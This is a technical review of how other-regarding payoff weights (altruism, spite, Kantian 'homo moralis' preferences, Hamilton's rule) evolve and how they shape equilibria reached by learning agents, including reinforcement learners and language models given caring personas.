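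The last two rows differ only in group size. In a larger group, one agent's weight has less effect on what the others do, so r* moves closer to selfishness and newcomers gain less by departing from it. With linear costs, the branching threshold falls towards zero as the group grows.

The simulations calculate payoffs from the equilibrium formula, so they confirm that the mathematics describes a finite population with random mutations, but they do not test whether agents would learn to reach the equilibrium. A population can evolve a long way towards lower payoffs before it splits. At σ = 0.1, two selfish agents would earn 0.1875 each, while two agents with the singular weight would earn 0.0764 each, about 60% less.

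### How much depends on the cost of effort

All of these simulations use a constant marginal cost of effort, which Cheikbossian and Peña describe as the standard assumption in economic models of public goods when benefits have diminishing returns. Branching disappears if costs rise steeply enough. For pairs with α = 0.5, their formulas give no branching at any σ once β reaches 1.25. This threshold is at most about 1.31 across all values of α and all group sizes, so with quadratic costs (β = 2) the population never branches, however easily one agent's effort can replace another's.

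Branching is also impossible in this game if agents inherit an effort rather than a weight. A rare newcomer's partner then does not adjust, so only the curvature in the newcomer's own effort matters, and that is always negative. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed in 2004 that inherited efforts can branch into cooperators and defectors in a different public goods game. Cheikbossian and Peña point out that this result requires the marginal cost of effort to fall as agents contribute more, which is hard to find in human work because people have limited time. Larger groups widen the range of conditions for branching in that game, the opposite of their effect in this one.

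### The linear-quadratic game

Lehmann and Mullon also study the evolution of weights in Bester and Güth's game, where an agent with effort x and a partner with effort y earns x(ky + m − x). Cheikbossian and Peña worked out both stability tests for this game. At the singular weight k/(2 − k), their results imply

∂²f/∂v² = (1 + k/2) × dD/dr.

The slope dD/dr is negative for every nonzero k below 1, so the singular weight is convergence stable in that range. The second derivative becomes positive, and the population branches, only when k falls below −2 and the factor 1 + k/2 turns negative.

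The response curve gives the same threshold. Here the partner's best response is a straight line, so B″ is zero, and the payoff is linear in the partner's effort, which removes another term. At the singular weight, B′ = k/(2 − k), and the remaining terms sum to −2 + 2k²/(2 − k). For k below 1, this sum is positive only if k < −2. Bester and Güth restricted k to values between −1 and 1, so their stable weight passes both tests.

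This kind of analysis is also not straightforward when k is below −2. If efforts cannot be negative, two selfish agents then have additional equilibria in which one chooses m/2 and the other makes no effort. A population that starts out selfish would follow the calculated path towards the singular weight only if its members kept choosing the equilibrium with equal efforts.

Cheikbossian and Peña attribute the difference between the two games to their richer model of production, which lets substitutability vary. But their formulas suggest that the cost of effort is just as important. The linear-quadratic game, which has quadratic costs, does not branch, and neither does the public goods game when its costs are quadratic.

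### What remains of the stable weight

The rule about complements and substitutes, already present in Bester and Güth's working paper *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994), correctly gives the sign of the weight towards which a population moves in the public goods game, but it does not determine whether the population will keep that weight. The population evolves towards spite with both σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, but it stays there only with σ = 0.3; with σ = 0.1, it starts to divide.

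The same applies to Alger and Weibull's more general rule, which also relies on a zero-slope condition. In Bester and Güth's game, the slope is zero and the curvature has the right sign, so the new work does not overturn their result.

Cheikbossian and Peña argue that earlier studies usually assumed concavity in the weight, often implicitly, and examined only which weights resist invasion. The second criticism is too broad, because *The dynamic evolution of preferences* gave conditions for the long-run distribution of evolving preferences in general games.

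Konrad (2002), in *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, had already found that different weights can coexist. In contests, a particular mixture of altruists and envious agents is evolutionarily stable, and both types do better than members of a narrowly rational population. Konrad took the two types as given, while Cheikbossian and Peña showed how different types can arise from a population in which everyone starts with nearly the same weight.

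### Larger mutations, hidden weights and life after branching

The tests use derivatives at a single point, so they apply only to newcomers that differ slightly from residents. Just above the branching threshold, a newcomer that differs more can still earn more than the residents. For pairs with α = 0.5, β = 1 and σ = 0.187, the singular weight is −0.456 and is evolutionarily stable against small mutations, but a newcomer with a weight of −0.24 would earn about 0.1% more than the residents. Whether the population stays uniform in this case depends on how large its mutations are.

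Adaptive dynamics can still be a good approximation when its assumptions do not hold exactly. *A general condition for adaptive genetic polymorphism in temporally and spatially heterogeneous environments* (Svardal, Rueffler and Hermisson, 2014) applied it to genetic variety in changing environments. In simulations of reasonably large populations, its predictions remained accurate even when various assumptions failed. However, the study did not involve agents who respond to each other's preferences.

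Branching also requires partners to see each other's weights. If the weights are hidden, B′ and B″ are both zero, so the second derivative reduces to its first term, which is negative. Cheikbossian and Peña did not study weights that agents see only some of the time.

They also did not solve the dynamics after branching. A small example shows why two types can coexist at first. Suppose σ = 0.1 and a population contains only agents with weights of −0.60 and −0.75. Two agents of the first type earn 0.090 each when paired, and two of the second type earn 0.059 each. In a mixed pair, the first type does almost all the work and earns 0.074, while the second earns 0.093. Each type therefore does better than the other when it is rare. If neither weight can change, the population settles at 86% of the first type and 14% of the second, with both earning 0.088 on average.

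But further mutations can change both weights and may produce additional types. Lehmann and Mullon conclude that types can coexist in the long term only if they differ qualitatively in how their fitness responds to the mix of types in the population. Cheikbossian and Peña found that several types persisted in their simulations, but could not establish in general how many would survive, what weights they would have or whether the mixture would last.

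## When relatives behave as if they weighted each other's payoffs

In Bester and Güth's model and in Cheikbossian and Peña's, agents meet at random. Relatives, however, often carry the same genes. A gene for helping siblings can therefore spread even if nobody can see who carries it, because some of the siblings who benefit also carry it.

The biologist William Hamilton expressed this as a rule in 1964. Helping evolves if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. Hamilton also read the rule as a claim about what animals seem to want, with each valuing a relative's success at r times its own. Siblings would then act as if to maximise

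H(x, y) = P(x, y) + ½P(y, x),

where x is an animal's own action and y is its sibling's. This is the reward of an agent with a weight of ½. Hamilton's proof covers only additive payoffs. Bergstrom worked out what selection favours in other games.

### What a rare gene earns

Suppose everyone in a large population plays y with their siblings, until a mutation makes its carriers play x. Each animal inherits one copy of every gene from each parent. Bergstrom first considers a dominant mutation, which changes behaviour even in an animal with only one copy. A rare carrier almost always mates with a non-carrier, and each of their offspring inherits the mutation with probability ½. A carrier's sibling therefore plays x half of the time and y otherwise, so carriers earn on average

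V(x, y) = ½P(x, x) + ½P(x, y).

Everyone else earns P(y, y), which equals V(y, y). The mutation spreads if V(x, y) exceeds V(y, y), so a population can resist dominant mutations only if y is a best response to itself under V. Bergstrom calls V "semi-Kantian", after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting as one would want everyone to act. Among sisters that reproduce by cloning, a mutant's sister always plays x too, so selection favours whatever action maximises P(x, x).

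The gains from switching to x under the two functions are

V: P(x, y) − P(y, y) + ½[P(x, x) − P(x, y)]

H: P(x, y) − P(y, y) + ½[P(y, x) − P(y, y)].

Both start with the direct effect on the animal that switches. H then adds half the effect on a sibling that continues to play y. V adds half the effect on a sibling that has switched as well. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves

½[P(x, x) + P(y, y) − P(x, y) − P(y, x)].

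The bracket is Bergstrom's test for complements. If actions are complements, switching always gains at least as much under V as under H. So if no switch from an action gains under V, none gains under H, and every symmetric equilibrium of V is also an equilibrium of H. If actions are substitutes, every symmetric equilibrium of H is an equilibrium of V. With additive payoffs the bracket is zero, so V and H have the same symmetric equilibria, which gives Hamilton's result for siblings as a special case.

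Biologists had already argued over which function to use. According to Bergstrom, John Maynard Smith proposed in 1978 to use H to analyse games between relatives. A year later, Alan Grafen objected that an individual is more likely to meet its own strategy when it plays with relatives, and proposed a function equivalent to V. Maynard Smith accepted the point. Bergstrom then derived V from the inheritance of genes in a sexually reproducing species, and found how its equilibria relate to those of H.

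### Siblings in the two prisoner's dilemmas

In Game B, with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (8, 7, 3, 0), actions are complements. Two agents with a weight of ½ can remain in mutual defection, because ½ is below the upper threshold of 0.60. But a dominant gene for cooperation would invade a population of defecting siblings. Its carriers earn 7 when their sibling also carries it, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise. They average 3.5, while defectors earn 3. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for the weighted agents and resists invasion by a gene for defection. It is also the only equilibrium under V.

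In Game A, with payoffs (10, 6, 1, 0), actions are substitutes and the functions give different results for cooperation instead. An agent with a weight of ½, which is below the upper threshold of 0.67, would defect on a cooperator, so full cooperation fails H. It passes V because a gene for defection would fail in a population of cooperating siblings. The gene's carriers would earn 10 half of the time and 1 the other half, an average of 5.5, while cooperators earn 6.

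That result depends on mutants either always cooperating or always defecting. A gene that makes its carriers cooperate with probability ⅔ earns 6.17 among full cooperators, so it spreads. If animals can randomise, the only symmetric equilibrium under either function is to cooperate with probability 7/9, and siblings earn 5.41 each.

The functions can diverge widely, as in Bergstrom's stag hunt. If one hunter switches to stag while the partner keeps hunting hares, the partner gains nothing, so no weight on the partner's payoff can make the switch worthwhile. But a gene for hunting stag spreads among siblings who hunt hares whenever the stag is worth more than 2 to each hunter.

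### Equal slopes, different curvature

When actions are continuous and payoffs are smooth, V and H have the same candidates for an equilibrium. P₁ and P₂ are the slopes of P(x, y) in an animal's own action and in its sibling's. At x = y, the slope of V in x is ½(P₁ + P₂) + ½P₁, which equals P₁ + ½P₂, the slope of H. The same actions inside the range therefore have zero slope under both functions.

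Bergstrom proved that if V and H are also both concave in an animal's own action, every symmetric equilibrium of one is an equilibrium of the other. Concavity of P in that action is not enough, because the second derivatives at x = y are

H: P₁₁ + ½P₂₂

V: P₁₁ + P₁₂ + ½P₂₂.

The cross-derivative P₁₂ appears only in V, so complements make V less concave than H. H and V are both concave if P₁₁, P₂₂ and P₁₂ are never positive, but this condition excludes complements. In Bester and Güth's game, where P(x, y) = x(ky + m − x), the second derivatives are −2 for H and k − 2 for V. Both are negative for every k between −1 and 1, so siblings with inherited efforts behave exactly as if each gave the other's payoff a weight of ½.

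Game B illustrates the opposite case if an action is a probability of cooperating. Agents with a weight of ½ have an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability ⅙. V also has zero slope there, but it curves upwards, so a mutant that cooperates with a higher or lower probability would spread. Because of this curvature, the size of mutations also matters when everyone defects. A mutant that cooperates with probability x then earns 3 − x/2 + x², which exceeds 3 only if x is above ½. If mutations change this probability only slightly, siblings can keep defecting after all.

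### Recessive genes

A population that resists dominant mutations can still fall to recessive ones, which change behaviour only in animals with two copies. While such a gene is rare, nearly every animal with two copies has two parents with one copy each. Bergstrom counted the copies in those families, looking only at sibling pairs whose behaviour the gene affects. One fifth of the copies are in pairs where both siblings play x. Three fifths are in animals that play x while their sibling plays y. The remaining fifth are single copies in animals that still play y but have a sibling that plays x. The average payoff to the gene is therefore

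W(x, y) = ⅕P(x, x) + ⅗P(x, y) + ⅕P(y, x),

which equals ⅖(V + H). An action that is an equilibrium under both V and H therefore resists recessive mutations too. With complements, passing V is enough, since the action then passes H as well. With substitutes, H is the safer test. A recessive gene for defection earns 6.2 among the cooperators of Game A, more than the usual 6, although a dominant one would earn only 5.5. The strategy of cooperating with probability 7/9 resists both kinds. Bergstrom proved that games with finitely many actions and substitutes always have such a strategy, provided animals can randomise.

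In Game B, a recessive gene for cooperation would earn 3 among defectors and only break even. A dominant mutation would earn 3.5, so siblings could escape mutual defection more easily that way.

### From siblings to any degree of assortment

The half in V is the chance that a rare mutant's partner is also a mutant. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) replaced it with a general index of assortment, σ, which is 0 for random pairs, ¼ for half-siblings and 1 for clones. Learned behaviour can produce assortment too. If each child copies its parents with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult, σ between siblings is ρ²/2, because the family connection matters only if both copied their parents.

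(The same reasoning applies to Alger and Weibull's example of two-man hunting teams, where a share γ of young men move to another village after learning their values at home. Both men must have stayed, so σ should be (1 − γ)². The paper states 1 − γ, although its proof multiplies the two probabilities in words.)

A rare mutant that plays x among residents who play y earns (1 − σ)P(x, y) + σP(x, x) on average. Alger and Weibull studied agents whose preferences have the same form,

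u(x, y) = (1 − κ)P(x, y) + κP(x, x),

and named them *homo moralis*. Such an agent weighs what it will earn against what it would earn if its partner acted the same way. The number κ is its "degree of morality", with κ = 0 being selfish and κ = ½ giving V.

In Alger and Weibull's model, agents inherit hidden preferences and know only how common each type is. Alger and Weibull proved that homo moralis with κ = σ is evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently, provided it has a single best response to its own equilibrium action. This holds because its equilibrium action already maximises the average payoff of a rare mutant, so no mutant can do better than copy it. If every possible action has a mutant type that always plays it, then a type is unstable whenever it always settles on an action that homo moralis would not choose in equilibrium.

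The theorem constrains behaviour more than motives. The same inequality protects any other population that always plays the action homo moralis plays, such as altruists with r = σ when the two equilibria coincide. In the two prisoner's dilemmas, altruists and homo moralis often have different equilibria. The table gives the weight r needed for altruists and the assortment σ needed for natural selection, which is also the κ needed for homo moralis.

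| Test | Game A: all cooperate from | Game A: all defect up to | Game B: all cooperate from | Game B: all defect up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists with weight r | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Selection, mutants do not randomise | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Selection, mutants can randomise | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

In Game B, both outcomes are stable for altruists over a wide range of r, but for homo moralis only when κ is between 0.20 and 0.43. Siblings, at ½, are above that range. Once agents can randomise in Game A, altruists and homo moralis have the same thresholds, and between those thresholds they cooperate with the same probability.

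### How this differs from altruism

An altruist considers how its action affects the other agent's payoff. Homo moralis considers what would happen if the other agent acted the same way, even if it knows that the other will not. Alger and Weibull compare the two in a public goods game where agents contribute x and y, and the agent contributing x earns √(x + y) − x²/2. Two selfish agents contribute 0.50 each. Two altruists who give each other's payoffs a weight of r = ½ contribute 0.66 each, as do two homo moralis agents with a degree of morality of κ = ½. But if the partner contributes nothing, the altruist raises its contribution to 0.83 and homo moralis only to 0.71. The altruist contributes more because it cares about the partner's loss.

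Acting as one would want everyone to act can also be less generous than acting selfishly. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two agents who both play A earn a small amount, say 0.5 each. If one plays A and the other plays B, the A player earns 2 and the B player earns 1. If both play B, they earn nothing. If a visitor arrives in a country where everyone plays A, both a selfish visitor and a complete altruist would play B, so the host would earn 2. A visitor with κ = 1 would play A with probability 0.6, because that would give the highest average payoff if everyone did the same, and the host would earn only 1.1 on average.

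Some experiments don't distinguish between these motives. In one that Alger and Weibull discuss, about half of the subjects preferred getting 375 while another person got 750 to both getting 400. With logarithmic utility, κ = 0.15 predicts that a person would give up about 27, close to the 25 that these subjects gave up. But an altruist with r = 0.15 would give up the same amount, because the effect of a gift on the recipient doesn't depend on what the recipient would have given. Distinguishing the two motives requires a game whose payoffs are not additive.

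Relatives who live together in small groups also compete with each other. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2019), in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations*, modelled many groups of fixed size connected by limited migration, with preferences again hidden. When material payoffs affect reproduction only slightly, stable preferences generally combine self-interest, a Kantian term and a separate weight on neighbours' payoffs. That weight can be negative because a neighbour's success may leave less room for an agent's own descendants. It rises with the risk of conflict between groups and can become positive. Closely related members of a small group therefore may not benefit each other overall.

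### When relatives can see each other's weights

Bergstrom argued that, in a constant environment, selection on preferences should produce the same actions as selection on actions. *Homo moralis* confirms this for hidden preferences, under the conditions of the theorem. The equivalence fails when a relative can see an agent's preference and respond to it. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, found that in that case selection on behaviour rules produces less cooperation in social dilemmas than Hamilton's rule predicts if actions are substitutes, and more if they are complements.

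The behaviour rule in their model is a weight on the partner's payoff. To find the stable weight a, suppose a mutant has a slightly higher one and so increases its action by a small amount. Its partner responds by b times as much, where b is the slope of the partner's best response. With probability σ, the partner is a mutant too and makes the same initial increase, to which the first mutant responds in turn. At a stable weight, these effects on the mutant's payoff must cancel:

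(P₁ + bP₂) + σ(P₂ + bP₁) = 0.

Each agent already plays its best response given its weight, so P₁ = −aP₂. Substituting this and dividing by P₂ gives

a = (σ + b)/(1 + σb).

If partners do not respond, b is zero and the stable weight a equals σ, as in Hamilton's rule. If pairs form at random, σ is zero and a equals b, which is the result for visible weights under random matching. For σ between 0 and 1, the stable weight is above σ with complements and below it with substitutes. Alger and Weibull's slides for *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule* state this ordering as a general proposition for smooth games with a single equilibrium for each pair of weights.

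In Bester and Güth's game, the slope b depends on a, since b = k(1 + a)/2. Solving the two equations for full siblings gives the values below, with efforts in units of m and payoffs in units of m².

| Siblings | k = 0.5: weight | Effort | Payoff | k = −0.5: weight | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.160 |
| Selection on actions | ½ (as if) | 0.800 | 0.480 | ½ (as if) | 0.364 | 0.165 |
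| Selection on visible weights | 0.77 | 0.898 | 0.495 | 0.23 | 0.383 | 0.163 |

When actions are complements, the sibling's response makes caring more advantageous than relatedness alone would. When actions are substitutes, that response reduces the stable weight from ½ to 0.23, but relatedness still prevents the spite that evolves between strangers.

### Relatedness as a reward for learning agents

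Most researchers who use relatedness to design rewards have started from Hamilton's formula. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025) gives each agent an artificial genotype, a string of integers. The similarity h of two agents is the share of positions where their strings match. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times the other's, which is H with h in place of ½. When an agent tries a different action, nothing makes its relative try the same one.

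In the first experiment, 64 agents each had a different one of the 64 possible genotypes of six genes with two variants each. They played prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating cost 1 and gave the other agent b. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and updates it after every round. They could recognise each opponent but not see its genotype. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose similarity to them was above 1/b and to defect against the others. Without the shared reward, they all defected.

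Rosseau and colleagues point out that this matches Hamilton's rule, but the reward already contains the rule, since cooperating changes the reward by hb − 1 whatever the opponent does. The experiment shows that simple learners can find a dominant action for each opponent. It doesn't test whether selection would favour that reward. Because the payoffs are additive, V would have produced the same threshold.

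A second experiment placed agents in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and made each agent use the same action with everyone. Cooperation became more common as the benefit b rose and as connections between communities became rarer, which follows from the reward formula. When connections are equally likely everywhere, an agent's neighbours have an average similarity of about 0.49, so cooperating raises an agent's reward on average only if b exceeds about 2. If communities were completely separate, the similarity would be 1 and any b above 1 would be enough.

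*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses an earlier reward, proportional to the number of copies of an agent's genes in the population. Its learning algorithm estimates the value of actions by averaging over the agent's family, weighted by kinship, so relatives' success counts directly, as it does in H.

Engineers have also applied Hamilton's inequality without reinforcement learning. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces reproduction with productivity and defines relatedness through agents' tasks or goals. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to safety, so an agent may accept more risk to protect a more critical neighbour. Both papers compare the cost of an agent's action with its weighted benefit to another agent. If that benefit also depends on what the other agent does, the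 comparison follows H and can differ from V.

To train agents on V, a designer would reward each one with (1 − h)P(x, y) + hP(x, x). The second term can be read from a payoff table, but in a Markov game, finding it would require running episodes in which the other agent uses a copy of the first agent's policy. Game B would distinguish V from H at h = ½, because when both agents defect, a learner that tries cooperation loses 0.5 if rewarded with H but gains 0.5 if rewarded with V.

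## Which equilibrium learning agents reach

In Game B, with payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (8, 7, 3, 0), two agents with the same weight between 0.14 and 0.60 can settle at either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on where they start and how they learn.

### A boundary that moves with the weight

Suppose each agent cooperates with some probability and keeps adjusting it in whichever direction raises its own reward. This is gradient learning in its simplest form. If the partner cooperates with probability q, switching from defection to cooperation changes the agent's reward by

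5r − 3 + 2(1 + r)q.

The agent therefore learns to cooperate more if q is above (3 − 5r)/(2 + 2r), and less if q is below it. This threshold is 0.58 at r = 0.3 and 0.17 at r = 0.5. Two agents that start by cooperating half of the time learn to defect at r = 0.3, where each gets a material payoff of 3, and to cooperate at r = 0.5, where each gets 7. The pure equilibria, in which neither agent randomises, are nevertheless the same at both weights.

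An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium. When the two agents start with different probabilities of cooperating, they reach mutual cooperation if the average of their probabilities is above the boundary. The last column of the table gives the share of all possible starting pairs that lead to mutual cooperation.

| Both agents' weight r | Boundary | Agents that start at one half | Starting pairs that lead to cooperation |
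|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | defect | 6% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | defect | 36% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | cooperate | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | cooperate | 94% |

Agents that start at one half switch from one outcome to the other at r = ⅓. (Neural networks usually adjust an underlying score rather than the probability itself. This changes the path of agents that start out differently, but not the boundary for agents that start out alike.)

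With substitutes, the starting point determines who cooperates. In Game A at r = 0.4, an agent has less reason to cooperate when its partner cooperates more, so any initial difference between them grows. If one agent starts with a 0.51 probability of cooperating and the other with 0.49, the first ends up always cooperating and the second always defecting.

### One agent that cares

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) report in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that earlier work had found that rewarding both agents for their joint payoff changes the basins of attraction in a stag hunt. They applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks choose the actions, and asked what happens if a designer controls only one of the agents.

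In their version of the game, two agents that hunt together get h each, and two that forage get m each. If only one hunts, it gets g and the forager gets c, with h > c ≥ m > g. An agent that maximises (1 − α) × own + α × partner's payoff prefers to hunt if it expects its partner to hunt with probability above

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)]/(h + m − g − c).

This threshold falls as α rises, because the partner's safe payoff partly compensates the agent for hunting alone. It reaches zero at α = (m − g)/(c − g). The agent then has no reason to forage, whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner that sees it hunting learns to hunt too. Joint hunting is therefore the only outcome even if just one agent gives enough weight to its partner's payoff.

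How much concern for the partner is enough depends on c. If a forager earns the same whether or not its partner hunts, then c = m and the required α is 1, which means no concern for oneself. Smaller weights still enlarge the basin. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's matrix game, where h = 2, c = m = 1 and g varied, equal concern for both agents (α = 0.5) halves p*. Under the simple gradient rule, two selfish agents that start at one half learn to hunt only if g is above 0. If one of them is prosocial, they learn to hunt if g is above −1, and if both are, they learn to hunt at any g. In the simulations, which started from random policies, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, although neither guaranteed success.

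A single agent has less influence in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, because the outer agents played only with the centre. Making one agent prosocial helped much less when every agent played with all the others. In a "weak-link" game, each agent's effort reduces its own reward, and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit. Coordination in this game remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial. An agent benefits nobody by raising its effort above the group's lowest, so caring about others' rewards gives it no reason to do so.

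Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of agents in three games on a 5 × 5 grid. In the first, plants were worth 1 point and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if they reached it together, but an agent that reached it alone lost points. In the second, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, but a mature one gave 2 points to both. In the third, the agents earned 1 point each for every step they took together along a lit path, and if one left the path, the other received a penalty that grew with the length of the walk. The researchers also changed the Atari game Pong so that each hit earned both players a point, and when one player missed the ball, the other was penalised in proportion to the length of the rally. The agents learned from raw pixels over 380,000 games.

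Across the four games, prosocial rewards generally helped pairs coordinate, and greater risk made coordination harder. A single prosocial agent helped in the plant-picking game but hardly at all in the stag game. Agents that move at random often pick a mature plant by accident, so they soon learn that waiting is rewarded. The stag chased the nearest agent, which usually met it alone and learned to keep away. In a version where the stag ran from the agents, they never learned to hunt because they almost never reached it together by chance. The size of a basin therefore depends on what agents happen to find while exploring, as well as on the payoffs at the equilibria.

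The theorem requires that a selfish partner prefer hunting with a hunter to exploiting one, but in a prisoner's dilemma a selfish partner prefers to exploit. In Game B, it would always defect, exploiting an agent whose weight is above 0.60. A partner with a weight of 0.3 would rather return cooperation, because it values mutual cooperation at 9.1 and exploitation at 8. Two agents with this weight still learn to defect if each starts with a one-half probability of cooperating. If one of them has a weight of 0.5 instead, both learn to cooperate, and each earns 7 rather than 3. One agent's concern can therefore lead a partner to cooperate only if the partner would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

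Peysakhovich and Lerer mention two further drawbacks. If an agent barely affects others, including their rewards in its own mostly adds noise, which slows learning. If the partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better by being selfish.

### Altruism that fades during training

If agents need the weight only to enter the right basin, a designer could remove it once they are there. In the stag hunt with payoffs (3, 4, 1, 0), selfish agents learn to hunt stag only if they start by doing so more than half of the time. If they start with a probability of 0.3 but have a weight of ½ early in training, hunting stag is the better choice whenever the partner might do the same, so both agents hunt it more and more often. Once the probability passes one half, the designer can set the weight to zero and the agents will keep learning to hunt stag. They end up selfish, but each gets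 a payoff of 4 instead of the 1 they would have got without the weight.

The same method fails in Game B. Agents with a weight of 0.5 learn to cooperate, but once the weight falls below 0.14, each agent gains by defecting. Further training then brings them back to mutual defection. Temporary altruism can lead agents to a better equilibrium only if that outcome is also an equilibrium for selfish agents.

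In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) tried temporary altruism in a competition on simulated climate negotiations. In their design, regions make conditional offers, such as cutting emissions by a certain amount if the world average reaches a certain level, and the largest set of compatible offers becomes binding. In theory, this makes efficient cooperation an equilibrium even for selfish regions.

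Each region trained on (1 − α) × own payoff + α × the average payoff of all regions. With α near 1, the regions have almost the same objective, so they should find an outcome that no region can improve on without hurting another. As α then fades, Heitzig and colleagues expected them to move to a nearby equilibrium that was still efficient. They tested several schedules, all with α at zero for the last third of training, and found no significant improvement in the final reward. (The main text is more positive than the appendix. It credits the method, together with changes to the negotiation rules, with a tendency towards more ambitious cuts.)

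This is weak evidence against temporary altruism, because the same learning algorithm also fell short on a much simpler problem. In a test game with two regions, the total payoff was 1.442 without negotiation and 1.496 at best. Each region could secure the best outcome by offering to cut emissions by 60% if the average cut was also 60%. The learners reached only about 1.47. Heitzig and colleagues suspected that the algorithm caused the shortfall. It chose from a list of discrete actions instead of adjusting a continuous one, and each learner treated the others as fixed although they were all changing. A better offer then brings no reward until the other regions have learned to accept it.

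### Learning rules that favour some equilibria

A different learning rule can make the starting point irrelevant. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) studies a rule in which each agent holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a slightly randomised best response to it for many rounds. From time to time, the agent checks whether the belief fits what the others did. If it doesn't, the agent draws a new belief at random. If it does, the agent still occasionally draws a new one, and is more likely to do so when its expected reward is low.

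Yang and Wu proved that when this exploration is rare, agents spend nearly all of their time close to the equilibria that give the worst-off agent the highest reward. The worst-off agent is the most likely to explore and disrupt the current outcome, so an outcome lasts longest when that agent has a high reward.

In Game B at r = 0.3, each agent's reward is 9.1 under mutual cooperation and 3.9 under mutual defection. Yang and Wu's rule therefore selects cooperation, although gradient learners that start at one half would defect. Cooperation in Game B requires a weight of 0.14 under this rule, ⅓ for gradient learners that start at one half, and 0.60 for gradient learners regardless of where they start.

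The rules also lead to different outcomes in Game A at r = 0.4. When one agent cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 4. In the equilibrium where each cooperates 62% of the time, both get 6.7, so Yang and Wu's rule selects this randomised equilibrium. Gradient learners move away from it unless they start with exactly the same probability.

Agents can also differ in how strongly a low reward makes them explore. Yang and Wu found that equilibrium selection can favour an agent that explores more readily than the others, because an equilibrium lasts only if it satisfies this agent. However, their results describe long-run behaviour when exploration is very rare, and agents may take a very long time to leave a poor equilibrium.

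*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the result to Markov games and to agents that see only noisy signs of what others do. It applies the result to firms that choose output repeatedly and can respond to recent history. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, suitable settings of the learning rule ensure that even the least profitable firm earns more than in the one-shot equilibrium. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. These firms give no weight to each other's profits, so a high joint payoff among learning agents does not show that any of them gives weight to the others' rewards.

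### When learning does not settle

Agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Suppose that in Game B at r = 0.4, each agent always plays the best response to its partner's last action. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they swap actions at every step forever. Each earns 4 on average, compared with 7 or 3 at the equilibria. The cycle stops if the agents take turns updating their actions.

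In zero-sum games, giving weight to the other player's reward does not stop learning agents from cycling. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Gradient learners that take very small steps circle the equilibrium, where both choose heads half of the time, and those that take larger steps spiral outwards. If both players give the other's reward a weight of 0.5, this halves all the rewards, which only slows the movement.

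Convergence guarantees apply to particular classes of games. According to Yang and Wu's summary of the literature, agents that best respond to beliefs formed from past play reach a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, potential games and games solvable by repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies. Regret-minimising rules guarantee less, since agents using them may keep changing what they do.

### Language models told to care about others

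A language model can receive a weight as an instruction instead of learning from a weighted reward, but it may not play any equilibrium. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that models rarely reached Nash equilibria in classic games before fine-tuning (further training on examples or rewards), but did so much more often afterwards. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that predicting the partner's next action and responding to it may be enough to settle at some equilibrium. An agent would generally have to compare whole strategies to reach a particular cooperative equilibrium that depends on future consequences.

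*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the closest test of whether models act on a stated weight. They gave three models personas that cared only about their own payoff, equally about both players' payoffs, or only about the partner's. The models then played three social dilemmas against partners that followed a disclosed rule. They inferred the weights that best explained the models' choices, allowing for short-sightedness, repetition and random errors. With payoffs weighted as (1 − a) × own + a × other, the average inferred a was 0.05 for personas with an intended a of 0, and 0.93 for those with an intended a of 1.

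The models therefore followed the extreme instructions closely. They followed intermediate ones less precisely, at least when the instructions set how much money mattered relative to equality and the environment, another weight in the study. Intended values of ⅓ and ½ for this weight produced nearly the same behaviour in the games, with estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. Abels and colleagues stated the priorities in words, so some of the imprecision may come from the wording. Without a persona, the models weighted both players' payoffs about equally when they simply divided money, but gave the partner's payoff almost no weight in the games. A weight measured in one setting may thus be a poor predictor of the weight in another.

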